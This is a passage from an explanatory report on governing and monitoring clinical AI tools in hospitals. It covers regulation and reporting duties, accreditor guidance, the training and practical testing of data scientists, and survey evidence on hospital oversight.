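The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amending law had postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. These dates replace the August 2026 date given in the guide. Hospitals can use the extra time to prepare, since only 26% of hospital representatives in an EU study felt ready for the Act. Device law and data protection law already apply.

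If a hospital has reason to think that a system presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, Article 26 requires it to inform the manufacturer and the authority and suspend use. But when the renamed laboratory field weakened the deterioration alert, suspending the alert would have protected fewer patients than keeping it on and adding manual scores. A hospital in that position should call the authority at once and explain why switching the tool off would be more dangerous.

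In the United Kingdom, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates software that counts as a medical device, and manufacturers must report serious incidents to it. England's health service also has a standard, DCB0160, for organisations that put health software into use. It requires them to appoint a clinical safety officer, who must be a registered clinician, and to keep a record of hazards and how they have reduced them. DCB0160 comes closer than the FDA's rules to requiring a hospital to have someone like a tool owner.

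### The Joint Commission and CHAI guidance

US hospitals also answer to accreditors. The largest, the Joint Commission, formed a partnership in June 2025 with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a non-profit founded by clinicians that includes companies. The Joint Commission (2025) expected the partnership's work to reach more than 80% of US healthcare organisations and programmes. CHAI (2025) announced the partners' first guidance on 17 September. It has seven elements, and the 300-bed hospital would meet some more fully than others.

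| Element | What the hospital should do | Position of the 300-bed hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Policies and governance | Set up oversight by several professions; report AI activities and adverse events to the board | Has a stewardship group; needs a regular report to the board |
| Privacy and transparency | Protect data; tell patients about AI that affects their care; obtain consent where relevant | Gives a notice on admission; asks before recording consultations |
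| Data security | Encrypt data, control access, keep audit logs, plan for incidents | Can extend its existing IT security work to AI |
| Quality monitoring | Get test results from vendors; monitor tools after launch, more often if they are closer to patient care | Has a silent run and monthly figures |
| Voluntary, blinded reporting | Send reports without identifying details to independent bodies | Has an AI flag on its own form, but no route to such a body |
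| Risk and bias assessment | Test on local data; audit for bias regularly | Measures patient groups, but small groups take months |
| Education and training | Train staff for their roles; give them documentation on each tool | Trains users of the alert; must do the same for other tools |

The fifth element adds the most to what a hospital can do alone, because independent bodies could combine reports of rare harms. Under the second element, which is much vaguer, patients should be told about AI "when appropriate" and give consent where "relevant". Palmieri and colleagues ask whether every radiology report would then need a disclaimer, given that doctors don't seek consent for each scalpel. Hospitals have to decide that themselves, perhaps using the three levels (disclosure, assent and informed consent).

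#### Playbooks and certification

The Joint Commission and CHAI called the guidance an initial, high-level document. They added detail in June 2026. CHAI released a set of governance playbooks, and the Joint Commission launched a certification about a week later (Healthcare Innovation, *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*). The playbooks cover AI policies and committees, risk assessment, management of a tool throughout its life, data use and vendor oversight.

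*Joint Commission Launches AI Governance Certification for Health Care* (Hooper Lundy & Bookman, 2026) describes a voluntary certification with standards in five areas: governance, data management, risk and bias reduction, monitoring, and transparency and training. It assesses the organisation and doesn't certify individual AI products or uses. A certified hospital could therefore still have a bad sepsis alert, although it should be more likely to detect the problem.

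Certification provides some of the outside checks that local oversight lacks, but only for hospitals that apply for it, and those that do are likely to be the best prepared. Accreditation requirements would cover many more hospitals, because hospitals rely on accreditation to bill insurers. When Palmieri and colleagues wrote, the Joint Commission had not added the AI guidance to its accreditation requirements. Antibiotic stewardship went from public health guidance in 2014 to a Joint Commission standard in 2017 and a federal rule in 2019, so voluntary guidance on AI could eventually become compulsory too.

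#### The cost of compliance

Palmieri and colleagues expect compliance to require substantial new spending. A hospital has to run a committee, find executives who understand AI, and measure errors and bias continuously. They cite a survey in which 61% of hospitals that used AI had tested its accuracy on their own data, and only 44% had tested it for bias. A small community hospital is more likely to buy a finished product and trust the vendor.

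Hospitals that can't comply may also face more legal risk. Courts judge negligence by what reasonable care would have required, and they can consider guidance from reputable bodies. A doctor could cite these guidelines to argue that checking the tool was the hospital's job. Palmieri and colleagues add that courts might make allowances for a hospital with few resources, but it can't count on that when planning its budget.

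They also question why thousands of hospitals should repeat the same work. State agencies license doctors, so hospitals don't test every doctor's competence from scratch, but AI has no equivalent agency. The analogy is good, but it supports dividing the work between a central body and the hospitals. A licensed doctor still needs each hospital's permission to practise there, and the hospital decides which procedures to allow. Similarly, a central body could check an AI system's training data, documentation and basic accuracy once. Each hospital would still have to choose its threshold, test the connection to its own records and measure the response on its wards.

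CHAI has proposed a network of private laboratories to do the central part. The Biden administration supported the idea and the Trump administration opposes it. Critics fear that a coalition with many industry members would entrench the largest vendors and act as an unofficial regulator. A laboratory paid by vendors would have a reason to be lenient. It would have less reason to be if hospitals shared the cost instead, and a 100-bed hospital would pay far less than it would for its own study.

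### Who must report what

In the United States, a hospital must report a death or serious injury that a medical device may have caused or contributed to. The faulty deterioration alert missed 16 patients, two of whom might have been helped by an earlier visit. If either suffered a life-threatening deterioration, the hospital would probably have to send the manufacturer a formal report within ten working days, in addition to the tool owner's call on Saturday. The patient whose low score the nurse questioned on Friday recovered, so a report to the FDA about that case would be voluntary.

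| Who reports | What | To whom | When | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US hospital | Death that a device may have contributed to | FDA and manufacturer | Within 10 working days | Compulsory |
| US hospital | Serious injury that a device may have contributed to | Manufacturer, or FDA if the manufacturer is unknown | Within 10 working days | Compulsory |
| US hospital | Summary of the year's device reports, if it made any | FDA | By 1 January | Compulsory |
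| US hospital | Malfunction that harmed nobody | FDA or manufacturer | Any time | Voluntary |
| US hospital | AI safety event, without identifying details | Independent body | No fixed limit | Voluntary, under the Joint Commission and CHAI guidance |
| Manufacturer selling in the US | Death, serious injury, or malfunction that could cause either if it recurred | FDA | Within 30 days; 5 working days if urgent action is needed | Compulsory |
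| EU hospital | Serious incident with a high-risk AI system | Manufacturer first, then distributor and authority | Immediately | Compulsory from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Manufacturer selling in the EU | Serious incident with a medical device | National device authority | Within 15 days, sooner for the gravest cases | Compulsory |
| Manufacturer selling in Great Britain | Serious incident with a medical device | MHRA | Within 15 days, sooner for the gravest cases | Compulsory |
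| UK hospital staff | Suspected problem with a medical device | MHRA, in England through its Yellow Card scheme | As soon as possible | Voluntary for individual staff |

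## Training data scientists to take part

In the stewardship group, the data scientist is often the one who must recognise a fault before the hospital can report it. A degree in statistics or computer science teaches the calculations for measuring a tool's performance, but it may well leave out how a hospital produces its numbers, what a nurse does when a page arrives, and how to tell a senior doctor that a favourite tool isn't working.

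### What the work requires

Five tasks make up most of the job, and each has a typical mistake.

| Task | Knowledge needed | Mistake without it |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the measures | What the tool is for, how staff use its output, whom its errors harm | Reporting an AUC when nurses need to know how many pages are false |
| Read a signal | Random variation, quality improvement, how staff produce health records | Mistaking a change in billing codes for drift |
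| Find its cause | Causal reasoning, clinical workflow, human factors | Recommending withdrawal of an alert because early treatment prevented the events it predicted |
| Explain it to people without statistics | Plain counts, and the decision the listener has to make | Letting a committee believe that 70% sensitivity means 70% of pages are correct |
| Say when the data can't answer | Sample size, missing outcomes, limits of before-and-after comparisons | Promising executives a figure for lives saved |

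#### How staff produce health records

A data scientist who has spent a morning in a hospital's coding office would ask about documentation before reporting that a model has drifted. Coders assign billing codes after a patient goes home, using what the doctors wrote, so a change in documentation can change a model's measured performance. Suppose a sepsis score flags 40 of the 50 patients whose records carry a sepsis code, a sensitivity of 80%. The hospital then asks doctors to document sepsis more fully, and the coders find 65 cases among similar patients. The score still flags 40 of the 50 cases that would have been coded before, but only six of the 15 milder cases that would have been missed. Its sensitivity drops to 46 out of 65, or 71%, although the software has not changed.

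Missing test results are just as easy to misread. Doctors order a lactate test when they are worried, so patients without a result are mostly the healthier ones. If a data scientist fills each gap with the average of the measured results, those patients will look as ill as those who were tested. A gap can also mean the laboratory connection has failed, as it did when the record-system update renamed a field. The table looks the same in both cases, so somebody has to phone the laboratory to find out which it is.

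The data scientist can learn much of this only by watching, because written procedures describe what staff should do but leave out the delays and shortcuts. Two exercises are useful: following a single blood pressure reading from the cuff to the database and recording the time of each step, and standing beside the nurse in charge when a page arrives and noting what the nurse had to stop doing. At least one of these visits should be at night, when fewer people can respond.

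#### Chance, causes and human factors

People trained in quality improvement learn to plot results over time before explaining them. Suppose ten equally good wards each check 80% of flagged patients within 30 minutes on average, and each ward has 28 flagged patients a month. The worst ward in any month will score about 68% by chance alone. If the hospital sends that ward a trainer, its score will probably return to about 80% the next month whether or not the training helped. A data scientist who doesn't expect this will credit the trainer, and the hospital may pay to train the other nine wards.

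If one ward is slow every month, chance is no longer a good explanation. A data scientist trained in human factors, the study of how people, equipment and surroundings work together, might check whether the pager sounds the same as the one for routine deliveries, or whether the nurse needs four clicks to see the score. Someone who has studied only models is more likely to suggest a new threshold.

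Data scientists can't answer some questions from the hospital's own data. Executives at the 300-bed hospital will want to know whether the deterioration alert saves lives. If 40 of 2,000 patients die each month and the alert prevents one death in ten, the hospital would need about 73,000 admissions before launch and another 73,000 afterwards to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Each period would last about three years, during which staff, treatments and patients would all change. The data scientist should tell the executives that the hospital's death rate can't show whether the alert saves lives, and offer the process measures instead.

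#### Law, privacy and ethics

A data scientist needs to know enough medical device law to recognize when to call the compliance officer. If they log a reportable fault as an ordinary software bug, most of the ten working days that a US hospital has to report it could pass. Retraining a bought model, or using it on children when the manufacturer tested it on adults, may also take it outside the use the regulator cleared.

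Privacy mistakes often look harmless. A slide about "the 97-year-old on Ward 6 on Friday night" identifies the patient without a name. *Training Ethically Responsible AI Researchers* (Yuan, Vanea and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a programmer who leaves login details in publicly visible code, which could expose research participants' data to anyone online. *ONRAMP-AI-VRAR*, a protocol for psychotherapy that combines AI with virtual reality, turns such concerns into skills a supervisor can observe: drawing a map of where the data go, reading an access log and interpreting a bias audit. The protocol is for clinicians, but these exercises would also suit data scientists.

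The ethicist can lead the stewardship group's discussion of fairness, but the data scientist makes many of the choices that affect it before the group meets. These include which events to count, which patient groups to compare and how to handle records with no ethnicity. A data scientist who doesn't know that equal calibration and equal sensitivity can conflict may report whichever looks better and call the tool fair.

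#### Speaking up

Manufacturers who dislike a hospital's figures often say the hospital used the wrong definition. The best preparation is for both sides to agree on a definition in writing before the silent run. The data scientist can then ask the manufacturer to calculate its own figure for the same patients, so that both sides argue from the records rather than from reputation.

A senior doctor is hard to challenge, particularly for a data scientist on an administrative pay grade. Training can include rehearsing a short statement of the finding, the harm and the action requested, such as "Since Tuesday the alert has missed 16 patients. I want manual scores on every ward tonight." Rehearsal won't protect anyone whose contract depends on the tool's owner, so the data scientist should report to the chair of the stewardship group and be able to take concerns to the board.

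### Proposals for training

Panch and colleagues propose that the clinical AI department oversee the training of clinicians and data scientists in human-computer interaction, the science of putting decision support into practice, and algorithmic fairness. They don't specify the hours, the assessment, or whether the two professions would train together. Joint training would matter because a doctor could explain to a data scientist why a test is missing and learn how the gap affects the model.

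*Physicians’ and Machine Learning Researchers’ Perspectives on Ethical Issues* (Kim, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) supports having people trained in both fields. It draws on interviews with 10 machine-learning researchers and 11 physicians from six US academic institutions, held between November 2020 and April 2021. In response to open questions, 18 of the 21 brought up ethical problems in the earliest stage of a project, when a team decides what problem to solve and whether AI is needed at all. Both groups complained that academic careers reward new algorithms more than useful ones.

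One researcher said of the present safeguards that "the system relies on people like me doing the right thing." Many interviewees wanted closer links between the fields, and another researcher asked for more people who deeply understand both the subject matter and the algorithms. Several researchers said computer science courses neglected ethics. One wanted ethics taught in "every single class" instead of in a separate course that students sit through and forget. Others wanted medical students to learn some computer science.

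These interviews are good evidence of what people in the field find frustrating. They don't show that dual training produces safer tools, because nobody compared teams with and without it. The sample was also selective, since the team invited 61 people found through the literature and experts' recommendations, and included no nurses, patients or ethicists. The interviews were about developing tools, but the early question about purpose matters just as much to a group that reviews a finished product.

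Joseph (2025), in *Enabling Responsible, Secure and Sustainable Healthcare AI*, discusses training from the employer's point of view. He proposes teaching data scientists and engineers about clinical workflow, biostatistics, regulation and the peculiarities of health data, and he recommends fellowships and rotations. However, in his examples of rotations, clinicians shadow IT staff or join the data-science group, and no engineers spend time in clinical settings. Joseph, a solutions engineer and the paper's only author, reports results from two pilots of AI tools but did not measure what the technical staff learned.

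*Locating ethics in data science* proposes ethics modules within technical courses, plus regular meetings where people who process data discuss the possible consequences of their work. A stewardship group could easily add these meetings to its calendar, and they would continue after the courses end, when data scientists face cases their lecturers did not anticipate.

### What universities teach

In *Data Provenance and Ethics in the Curricula of U.S. Health AI Education*, Giancotti, Santucci and colleagues (2026) examined the advertised content of 36 health AI programmes at 21 US universities. Ethics appeared in 29 of them. Only eight covered how clinical data arise or how the resulting limitations affect a model, and none of the seven master's degrees did. A hospital that hires a graduate of one of those degrees should therefore check whether they understand how clinical data arise, including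 what billing codes are for.

The gap is probably real but smaller than these figures suggest. The researchers counted ethics as covered if a programme mentioned privacy or compliance anywhere, but counted data provenance (the conditions under which people produce the data) only if the programme described specific content. They also treated a topic as not taught if the programme's website didn't mention it, though a lecturer may spend three weeks on missing tests in a course listed only as "Health Databases". Giancotti and a co-author work at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which runs two of the eight courses that met the standard.

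One of those courses, HST.953, has students work alongside intensive-care clinicians to learn how the data in a medical record were produced. Such contact is unusual. Half of the 36 programmes offered team projects or mentored research, but only five deliberately mixed clinical and technical students or gave a team a clinical mentor. The programmes named 92 teachers, of whom 70 came from computing, informatics or statistics and 15 from medicine.

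Ma and Song (2024), in *Promoting AI Competencies for Medical Students*, found that guidelines for teaching AI to medical students gave more weight to evaluation and ethics than to data science and coding, and that medical schools lacked qualified instructors. The doctor and the data scientist on a stewardship group may therefore both have attended ethics lectures but never have examined a faulty dataset together.

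General ethics training may not be enough for this work. *Knowledge and Recommendations of Stakeholders Regarding Ethical Oversight of Data Science* covered 65 researchers, ethics committee members and policymakers in Nigeria. Fifty had received training in research ethics, but only eight had received any in the ethics of health data science.

#### Oxford's doctoral centre

The University of Oxford runs one of the better-documented programmes, a four-year doctorate in healthcare data science for people with a mathematical degree. When Yuan and colleagues described it in 2020, students took three lecture courses related to ethics. One covered data protection law, another current problems such as algorithmic bias and data sharing, and the third gave students a framework for testing their own research ideas.

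The students then had to apply the lectures. In the first year they completed two group data challenges and two individual projects, and presented an assessment of the ethical impact of each. Halfway through the second year they presented a similar assessment of their doctoral project to their supervisors and classmates. In one class, students discussed a data challenge they had just finished, then imagined themselves as the researchers in two cases adapted from real projects. The teachers asked them to analyse the ethical problem and expose their own assumptions, but they didn't have to agree on a solution.

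The evidence of change consists of reflections by two second-year students, who wrote the paper with two of their teachers. One student described learning to look for ethical problems at each stage of research, from its purpose to the software used to share code. The other had expected ethical questions to have a best answer, like an optimisation problem, but learned to work with uncertainty by consulting rules, precedents and colleagues. Neither described a project that had changed as a result. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that they don't yet know whether the students will become ethically responsible researchers.

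In the current version, each of the first two terms opens with a week on ethics, responsible research and collaborative working, according to the University of Oxford's *EPSRC Centre for Doctoral Training in Healthcare Data Science*. The first week covers data science in general and the second covers health care. The University of Oxford's *Healthcare Data Science (EPSRC CDT)* describes a two-week challenge at the end of each of these terms, in which students work with clinicians and policymakers on large healthcare datasets. Two ten-week research projects follow, and students can later take an ethics placement.

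A hospital can copy the requirement to write an ethical assessment for every project, even though it can't send its data scientist away for four years. The assessment takes perhaps a day per tool and gives the ethicist something specific to criticise. Working with clinicians on a dataset is useful too, though it can't replace time on a ward.

The University of Edinburgh uses case studies of clinical AI and a course on responsible research that follows a project from design to deployment. UKRI's *EPSRC Centre for Doctoral Training in Digital Health and Care* describes a plan to put engineering, computing, health and life-science students in one cohort at Bristol, so that they teach one another. The Bristol plan comes closest to the joint training that a stewardship group needs.

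### Short courses

*Building AI competence in the healthcare workforce* (Davidson, Jose and colleagues, 2025) describes a one-day workshop that the University of Florida held in April 2024 for clinicians and data scientists. Beginners first completed 12 hours of online preparation. On the day, they worked through six interactive lessons, from basic programming to a predictive model built on patient records, and heard three talks. They did two of the lessons, including the one on ethics, at their own pace.

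Experienced AI specialists took a separate track, where staff from the chip company NVIDIA taught them to generate images from text. The organisers chose this topic to attract people from outside health care, who could then meet clinicians at breakfast and lunch. The specialists learned little about medicine beyond what they picked up at these meals, even though the clinicians got a course in data science.

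Ninety people attended, and 41 completed a survey afterwards. They gave both their "before" and "after" ratings at the end, and rated their skills as higher on every learning objective. This method allows for the fact that people often discover during a course how little they knew at the start, but it can't show whether anyone could do the work. Only six people answered the follow-up survey nine months later.

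The workshop was part of a national research programme, and *Bridge2AI* (2025) describes the programme's wider curriculum. Its evidence of success is a set of anonymised examples, such as a bioethics researcher who used the training in work with clinical researchers. *Empowering professionals* (Ittenbach, McCourt and Macaluso, 2025) offers a template for an intensive course on clinical data science that covers professional roles and soft skills as well as technical foundations. The course is aimed at people who work in research, so a hospital would have to add material on ward work.

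### Fellowships and certificates

US physicians have a formal route into clinical informatics. The American Board of Preventive Medicine (ABPM) requires current certification in a medical specialty and at least 24 months in an accredited fellowship. An alternative to the fellowship, based on work experience, was due to close in 2025, according to ABPM's *Practice Pathway Closing in 2025*. Data scientists without a medical degree can't qualify, however much hospital experience they have.

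The American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA) created a health informatics certificate in 2021 that is open to data scientists. The University of Wisconsin–Madison reported that the first holders included Frank Liao, director of applied data science at the health system UW Health. Under AMIA's *AHIC Program Guide* (2021), revised in January 2026, someone with a master's or doctorate in computer science needs six years of relevant experience if informatics takes up at least half of their working time, and eight if it takes up less. Someone with only a bachelor's degree needs eight or ten years, respectively.

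The exam has 150 multiple-choice questions, each with three possible answers, and no practical test. Candidates have four hours and need a scaled score of 600 out of 800 to pass. Those who pass must renew the certificate every four years with evidence of continued practice and study.

AMIA is ending the programme, citing its performance and sustainability, and has announced no replacement. Existing holders keep the title permanently, so the certificate becomes less informative each year because employers can no longer assume that holders have kept up to date.

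An older certificate, Certified Professional in Health Informatics, requires a written exam and renewal every two years. According to O*NET OnLine, a US careers database, candidates need no more than two years of education after high school and no more than two years of work experience. The certificate may be useful for people who maintain records, but a hospital shouldn't treat it as proof that someone can evaluate a predictive model.

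*A Competency Framework for Medical AI Education* links each competence to Miller's levels, which medical teachers use to distinguish knowing a fact, knowing how to apply it, showing that you can, and doing it at work. Multiple-choice questions can test the first two levels. A stewardship group needs evidence of the third level, that a person has shown they can apply what they know, before it lets them approve an alert.

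### Dual training or a mixed team

A person trained in both medicine and data science can see that a statistical result is clinically absurd without waiting for a colleague to explain it. This helps in an emergency, but the training takes years. The physicians' fellowship alone is nearly 4,000 working hours, after medical school and specialty training. Such a person is also hard to replace, and nobody else in a small hospital can check their work.

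Training clinicians in data science is quicker if the aim is modest. *The New Gravity* recommends that medical students learn roughly how models work, how they commonly fail and how to verify their output, without becoming data scientists. Students could show what they have learned by criticising an AI system's clinical reasoning or reviewing simulated notes. This training would prepare a doctor to question a monitoring report, but probably not to find a programming error behind it.

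For most hospitals, a mixed team with some shared training seems the best choice. The data scientist only has to recognise when they need a nurse to explain a number, and the nurse only has to know that a monthly average can look good even if one week was bad. Neither needs the other's full training, such as how to treat patients or calculate a standard error. Large health systems could still employ a few dual-trained people to lead departments and teach teams at smaller hospitals.

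#### Voluntary training or a licence

Unlike a course, a licence would give data scientists a legal duty to refuse unsafe work, which would strengthen their position when they disagree with a senior doctor or manufacturer. Patients might also find it strange that someone may need a licence to fit a hearing aid when a data scientist doesn't need one to check a sepsis alert.

But a licensing board would need a test that distinguishes people who can do the job from those who can't, and nobody has published evidence that existing exams do this for the oversight of clinical AI. There are also too few qualified people. AMIA (2023) counted just over 125 certificate holders two years after the certification launched, and the United States has more than 5,000 hospitals. A compulsory licence would leave most hospitals without a qualified data scientist, and the smallest would probably wait longest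 for one.

A hospital can get some of the benefit by deciding which data scientists may approve high-risk tools, much as it decides which operations each surgeon may perform. Data scientists would have to pass a practical test first and repeat it every few years. Training could remain voluntary, because the hospital would judge what each person can do.

Researchers could then find out which training works. Barchi, Kasimatis-Singleton and colleagues (2013), in *Building research capacity in Botswana*, randomly assigned university staff and research ethics committee members to two forms of online training after they had attended seminars. Researchers could run a similar trial with data scientists, giving half of them a course now and the rest the same course later, and testing everyone in between. If training raised the share who found a serious fault from 40% to 75%, about 30 people in each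 half would be enough to detect the difference.

### A specimen curriculum

The curriculum below combines the five tasks with MIT's work alongside clinicians, Oxford's ethical assessments and the case for a practical test. Nobody has tried it in this form. It takes 120 hours, or half a day a week for 30 weeks.

| Part | Hours | Content | Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health records | 24 | Visits to the coding office and laboratory; missing tests; changed fields | Find three planted faults in an extract of records |
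| Ward observation | 24 | Three shifts, including one at night, with a nurse and the rapid-response team | Draw the steps from page to treatment, for a ward nurse to correct |
| Measurement and causes | 24 | Choice of measures, random variation, effects of treatment, sample size | Give two explanations for a fall in sensitivity and name the data that would separate them |
| Human factors and quality improvement | 12 | Alarm design, interruptions, charts over time | Test one small change on one ward |
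| Fairness and ethics | 12 | Choice of target, costs of errors, conflicting fairness measures | Write an ethical assessment of a tool in use |
| Law and privacy | 8 | Device reports, changes to bought models, identifiable details | Decide which of ten cases need a call to the compliance or privacy officer |
| Explaining and speaking up | 12 | Practice with a patient member; rehearsed disputes with a manufacturer and a senior doctor | Explain a result so that a listener can use it in a new case |
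| Practical test | 4 | A faulty monitoring report | Written corrections and an oral explanation |

The nurse and doctor on the stewardship group should join the parts of the training on ethics and on explaining results, which would take 24 hours each. They would learn what the data scientist can only find out from them, and the data scientist would practice explaining results to the people who will later hear the real ones.

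#### The practical test

The candidate has three hours, access to the raw records, and a monthly report on the deterioration alert in which the examiner has planted five faults. The report covers 2,000 admissions, of which the alert flagged 280. It gives 55 events, 35 of them among flagged patients, and a sensitivity of 64%. It concludes that the alert is working well and has ended cardiac arrests and unexpected deaths on the wards.

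| Planted fault | Good answer |
|---|---|
| A changed field has removed ten cardiac arrests and unexpected deaths, all among unflagged patients | Finds a count of zero suspicious, traces the field and corrects the sensitivity to 35 out of 65, or 54% |
| The summary gives 64% as the share of alerts that were correct | Corrects this to 35 out of 280, or one in eight |
| The conclusion credits the alert with ending deaths on the wards | Rejects the claim, because the zero came from missing records |
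| The report calls the alert equally good for patients who need an interpreter, because it flagged four of their five events | Explains that the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 28% to 99% |
| An appendix lists the age, ward and date for each patient who had an event | Removes it, and calls the privacy officer if anyone has already circulated the report |

A candidate who corrects the first fault might then prematurely recommend switching the alert off, because 54% is well below the 70% of the silent run. The number of unflagged events is still 30, however, which suggests that the percentage fell because treatment was successful. The candidate should ask for the rapid-response team's records and another month of data before recommending anything.

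In the last hour, the candidate explains the findings to a nurse and a patient member, who then have to say what they would do if the number of unflagged events rose to 45. An examiner playing a senior doctor presses the candidate to send the original report to the board because the meeting is that afternoon. A candidate who misses the lost deaths or agrees to send the report should fail, whatever their other marks.

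Candidates who know that a report contains faults will look harder than they would at work, and may see faults that aren't there. The examiner should therefore also give each candidate a sound report, in random order, and mark down anyone who recommends stopping an alert that works.

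## What hospitals have done and whether it works

A hospital can have a stewardship group that includes a well-trained data scientist and still not monitor its AI tools, and monitoring them does not guarantee that patients benefit. Surveys give a fairly good estimate of how many US hospitals have such groups and a rougher estimate of how many monitor their tools, but there is almost no evidence on whether patients benefit.

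### How many hospitals have a group

The American Hospital Association (AHA) runs the largest survey, which it sends every year to the chief executives of US hospitals. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, analysed the 2024 answers for the federal health department. Of the hospitals surveyed, 2,253 (51%) responded, and the researchers weighted the answers to represent the rest. They found that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI, which here includes older statistical scores. Of those, 66% said that a specific committee or task force was accountable for evaluating it, which means that nearly half of all US hospitals had such a group.

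Respondents to the AHA survey could name several accountable parties, and 74% did. A quarter named four. Chang and colleagues compare this overlap to banking, where front-line staff, risk managers and internal auditors each check the same model. But the AHA didn't ask who has the final say, so the overlap could equally reflect the confusion that the CAIDX interviews found in European hospitals.

Two smaller surveys from 2025 covered AI in general. HFMA, the US association of healthcare finance managers, surveyed 233 health system leaders. The CHIME Foundation, whose members are health IT companies and professional services firms, surveyed 51 healthcare organisations, and Censinet announced the results in *AI Adoption Survey Reveals Healthcare's Governance Gap And Drive Toward Agentic Usage* (2025). The 70% in the table also comes from the HFMA survey, as reported in Fierce Healthcare's *AI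 use is common among health systems. Fleshed-out governance is not*.

| Survey | Respondents | What they reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AHA, 2024 | 1,587 hospitals that use predictive AI | A committee or task force accountable for evaluating it | 66% |
| HFMA, 2025 | 233 health-system leaders | Any AI governance process | 70% |
| HFMA, 2025 | The same | Later-stage governance, plus an evolving or complete AI strategy | 18% |
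| CHIME Foundation, 2025 | 51 organisations | An AI governance committee | 84% |
| CHIME Foundation, 2025 | The same | A documented process that requires approval before use | 59% |

The 84% figure probably overstates how common committees are in hospitals generally. With 51 respondents, the true figure could be from about 72% to 92% even if they were a random sample, and Censinet's announcement gives no response rate. The gap between the last two rows is more informative, because about 43 organisations had a committee and 30 had a documented approval process, so at least 13 committees worked without one. Staff at those organisations may be able to start using a tool before the committee hears of it.

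Only five of the 51 organisations (10%) used automated product monitoring to detect AI. About half relied on informal discovery and about half on vendors' release notes. These figures describe how organisations found AI, not how many had an automated inventory of it, and a hospital could keep a good inventory by hand.

### How many monitor their tools

Paige Nong and colleagues published the best-known study of local testing in *Health Affairs* in 2025, using 2,425 hospitals' answers to the American Hospital Association's 2023 survey. According to the University of Minnesota, where Nong works, about 65% of hospitals used predictive models. Of the hospitals that used them, 61% had evaluated them for accuracy and 44% for bias, the same figures that Palmieri and colleagues cite.

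The second figure seems to count only hospitals that had tested all or most of their models for bias, so it probably understates how many had done any testing. Chang and colleagues, who analysed the same 2023 survey, report that 44% of hospitals were in this group and another 29% had tested some or a few of their models.

In 2024 the AHA first asked hospitals whether they evaluated or monitored tools after putting them into use. Of the hospitals that used predictive AI, 58% monitored all or most of their models, and another 20% monitored some or a few. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a review of hospital AI, gives 58.1% as the share of hospitals that did any monitoring, which appears to be the same misreading.

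A further 18% of hospitals answered "don't know", leaving about 3% that said they monitored nothing. The AHA asks the person who knows most about the hospital's IT to fill in the form. If that person doesn't know whether anyone monitors the models, a nurse who doubts an alert is unlikely to know whom to call.

Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025), in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, applied a stricter standard to the 2024 answers. They found that only 47% of hospitals did all three checks (accuracy, bias and monitoring after launch) on most or all of their predictive models, and 33% did none of them on that many models. Jordan Everson co-wrote all three studies, which all use the AHA survey, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

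Even the stricter figure is generous, because the question doesn't cover how often the hospital checks a model, what limits it sets or what it does when a model fails. A single check a month after launch would count, and so would the daily check for missing scores on the deterioration alert, which didn't detect that the laboratory field had been renamed.

The American Hospital Association's questionnaire (2026) is better in some respects. It asks about generative tools separately, which matters more now that generative AI has overtaken predictive AI in US hospitals, according to *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*. It also asks for what share of its tools the hospital has information on training data and test results. But it still doesn't ask how often anyone looks at the figures.

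### Large and small hospitals

Chang and colleagues break the 2024 answers down by type of hospital. The last three columns cover hospitals that use predictive AI and count only those that check all or most of their models.

| Hospitals | Use predictive AI | Test for accuracy | Test for bias | Monitor after launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 100 beds | 59% | 65% | 52% | 53% |
| 100 to 399 beds | 80% | 75% | 61% | 61% |
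| 400 beds or more | 96% | 74% | 61% | 65% |
| Independent | 37% | 41% | 31% | 38% |
| Part of a multi-hospital system | 86% | 76% | 62% | 62% |

Belonging to a hospital system seems to matter more for monitoring than size does. The gap in monitoring is 12 percentage points between the largest and smallest hospitals, and 24 between system members and independent hospitals. A 60-bed hospital in a large system can use the system's data scientists, whereas an independent 200-bed hospital has to find its own.

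Some of that gap may come from how hospital systems fill in the survey. If one central office answers for 30 hospitals, a policy on paper counts 30 times. For-profit hospitals reported testing for accuracy and for bias at the same rate, 85% in 2023 and 83% in 2024. Other types of hospital reported testing for bias much less often than for accuracy, so a few for-profit chains may have given the same answers for all their sites.

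Money probably explains part of the difference too. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports that, in the *Health Affairs* study, local testing was more common in hospitals with higher margins and in those that built their own tools. A survey of hospital leaders by the research firm Black Book, described by Advisory Board (2025), found that large health systems allocated a median of 6.8% of their 2026 IT quality or safety budgets to AI governance and safety, while small hospitals allocated 2.3%. At that rate, a small hospital with a $500,000 IT quality or safety budget would have $11,500 for AI, enough for 115 hours of an expert's time at $100 an hour.

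In the same survey, according to HIT Consultant, only 34% of leaders at the largest centres were highly confident that they could pass an audit of their AI, despite the centres' larger budgets. The figure was 15% at the smallest hospitals.

### Whether patients fare better

El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, reviewed research on clinical AI after its development. They searched four databases up to 28 February 2026 and found 628 unique records, but only 18 studies met their criteria. Most came from high-income countries, and radiology was the most common subject.

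The 18 studies include live monitoring, silent runs, methods for detecting drift, tests of robustness, and accounts of how hospitals organise oversight. They measured accuracy, calibration, changes in the data, false alarms, technical failures and feedback from users. A few followed tools in routine use:

- Rohren and colleagues (2025) found that false positives varied with the make of scanner, and recorded one probable case of automation bias.
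- Thomas and colleagues (2023) had consultants read images a second time to look for missed findings, and traced the causes of errors.
- Cook and colleagues (2026) tracked scans that went to the wrong software, along with technical failures and complaints. The hospital changed its routing rules and replaced a model.

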